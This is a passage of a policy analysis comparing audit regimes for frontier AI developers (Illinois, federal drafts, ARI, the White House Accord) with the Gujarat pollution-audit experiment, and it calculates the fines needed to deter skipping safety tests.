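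Europe also began checking cars after approval. Since September 2020, the European Commission has been able to test cars already on the market, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. New cars record their own fuel consumption. In the first results, for cars registered in 2021, petrol and diesel cars used about 20% more fuel than their official ratings, and plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official carbon dioxide figures.

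An AI regulator could copy both methods. Its staff could open ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer and run varied tests on the model that the public uses. It could also require developers to keep records of how their safeguards perform in real use, and inspect a random sample of those records with users' identities removed. Tests through the customer accounts would show whether the released model matches the one in the safety report, but they would miss models that only the company's employees use. The regulator would need access inside the company to check those.

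### Who the auditor works for

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the only American state law that requires independent audits of frontier developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the Act's duty to hire an auditor starts a year later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the findings.

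Those rules prevent the crudest conflict of interest, but a developer that dislikes the report can still hire a different auditor next year. An auditor who wants to keep the client therefore has a reason to be lenient, even though this year's fee is safe. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause developers the least trouble, with only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit to discourage rubber-stamping. He thinks the problem is that Illinois lacks the capacity to run a complex audit programme for technology companies in other states, rather than how the clause is drafted.

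The Illinois auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, but the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer that perfectly follows a weak framework could get a good report. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can require her to read them on its premises and can restrict her note-taking. The law does not expressly give her a right to test the model.

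After a bad finding, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, although the Attorney General can sue over the underlying violation. Officials may ask for the report, but the developer can redact that copy too. An official who needs the evidence behind a finding may have to contest the redactions to get it.

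The Great American AI Act draft would have created licensed "independent verification organisations". According to the Future of Privacy Forum, large developers would have had to hire one every six months to check whether they were complying and whether their protections were adequate. Federal officials could have ordered extra audits, including to validate earlier findings. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, adds that the draft would have shielded these organisations from liability, which would have removed one of the few reasons for an auditor paid by the developer to be strict.

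Bullock prefers the draft to Illinois's system because federal officials could write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke licences. He also points out that it was unclear what a developer had to do if the verifier found its protections inadequate. A company that hired a verifier and handed over its records might have been able to ignore the advice.

The FRONTIER Act, which replaced the draft's frontier provisions, would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Only very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether their protections are adequate. The bill treats protections as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest experts could disagree widely about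 whether they do.

The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This is a good incentive where failures come to light, but serious accidents should be rare, and a lenient verifier could keep its licence for years before one happened. Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certificates, and that threat did little until somebody repeated their measurements.

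**Government examiners.** ARI wants federal officials to do all the examinations at first. A team modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervisors at the largest banks would inspect each developer's practices, and other officials would test its models. If enough competent private verifiers later emerged, they could take over some of the checks on whether a developer follows its framework, but the government would always decide whether the framework is good enough.

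Even in ARI's final phase, the developer would choose one verifier for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. All fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs. Rotation would be compulsory, and only a limited share of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer. A marked difference between the two verifiers' findings would trigger a review. This is close to the Gujarat experiment, although the government would assign only one of the two verifiers and ARI does not propose paying verifiers for accuracy.

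Government examiners don't rely on the companies they examine for business, but they can be too few, lack expertise or be too friendly with those companies. Gujarat adopted private audits because people had lost confidence in its inspectors. ARI accepts that government probably can't carry out every examination as the number of developers and risks grows. Its proposal therefore depends on dedicated funding and on salaries that can attract people whom AI companies also want to hire.

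**The Accord's deadlines.** On 3 December 2026 the White House and the six signatories of its voluntary Accord agreed dates for its controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance, in the words of the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

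The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards. An auditor could use that month to criticise a weak draft, but a company could also write standards it already knows it will pass. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

| System | Who chooses and pays | Who can dismiss or replace the auditor | What the auditor judges against | After a bad finding |
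|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant; the regulator could withdraw the certificate | Pollution limits | The regulator could fine or close the plant |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers assigned; a central fund paid | The plant could not | Pollution limits | As before |
| Illinois | The developer | The developer | The law and the developer's own framework | Publication; a possible lawsuit |
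| Great American AI Act draft | The developer hires a licensed verifier | The developer, apparently; officials could revoke the licence | The law, and whether protections are adequate | Unclear, according to Bullock |
| ARI | Government examines first; later the developer and government each choose a verifier, with fees through a fund | Government controls accreditation and requires rotation | Federal minimum standards and the developer's framework | Government imposes any penalty |
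| Accord | The company | The company, apparently | The company's internal standards | No penalty |

### Which parts of the experiment carry over

A law could easily copy random assignment and central payment by having developers pay into a fund and letting the regulator choose auditors from a list. But Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of similar plants. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, each with its own systems, and an auditor might need months to understand one of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better where auditors need time to learn about each client. A regulator could assign an auditor for two or three years and forbid the developer to dismiss the auditor without the regulator's consent.

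Repeating the auditor's work is harder to copy in AI regulation, because two experts may disagree about whether a safety plan is adequate, while two colleges measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. The regulator could repeat the parts that have a definite answer, such as a refusal test, a log search or a count of security failures. It should do this within every audit, because re-examining a random fifth of the audits of five developers would mean checking only one audit a year. If it instead repeated a random fifth of the tests in each audit, it would have an 89% chance of checking at least one of ten falsified results (1 − 0.8^10).

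Paying AI auditors for accuracy could work for the same measurable parts. It would be a mistake to pay them for finding problems, because that would give them a reason to exaggerate. Gujarat's formula rewarded auditors for agreeing with the second measurement, whether the plant was clean or dirty.

### What a fine has to exceed

Even an honest audit changes little if ignoring it is cheap. Suppose a developer can release a model a month early by skipping tests that its own framework requires. The figures are invented:

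- The developer earns $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month.
- The new model adds 5% to revenue during the extra month, which is $50 million.
- After computing and other costs, the developer keeps 40% of that, or $20 million.
- Officials have a 50% chance of discovering the violation and proving it, and then impose the maximum fine.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Expected cost | Expected result for the developer |
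|---|---|---|---|
| California, or a first violation in Illinois | $1 million | $0.5 million | Gains $19.5 million |
| Repeat violation in Illinois | $3 million | $1.5 million | Gains $18.5 million |
| Great American AI Act draft, one violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | $15 million | Gains $5 million |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $360 million | $180 million | Loses $160 million |

The developer earns $1 million about every 44 minutes. To make skipping the tests unprofitable, the fine would have to be more than $40 million, the $20 million gain divided by the 50% chance of paying. A $1 million fine would be too small even if early release added much less than the assumed 5% to the month's revenue. With a 50% chance of paying, that fine is enough only if the increase is less than about 0.125%.

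The same assumptions give a gain of about $830,000 for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the level above which these state penalties apply. A $1 million fine would deter that company if officials were certain to catch it. A flat maximum therefore has the most effect on the smallest companies it covers, while a fine set as a percentage of turnover grows with the company.

The example leaves out several factors. One decision may break several clauses, each with its own fine. A company may also fear lawsuits from people its model harms, bad publicity or the loss of employees who care about safety. But regulators seldom impose the maximum fine, and beating a rival by a month may be worth far more than a month's sales.

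An order to withdraw the model can remove the gain more directly. A developer that had to take the model off the market for a month would lose roughly what it gained by releasing early, and officials wouldn't have to estimate its profits. Customers would suffer too, so such an order suits serious violations better than late paperwork. None of the three state laws lets officials order a withdrawal.

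Larger penalties also give companies more reason to hide problems. The Illinois law sets the same maximum penalty for breaking a company's framework as for failing to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, so the fine for concealment need not be larger than the fine for the original violation. ARI would not penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, and would protect one that corrects errors in its filings in good faith. A legislature could go further by capping fines at a low amount for violations that a company reports and fixes promptly, and at a percentage of turnover for those it conceals.
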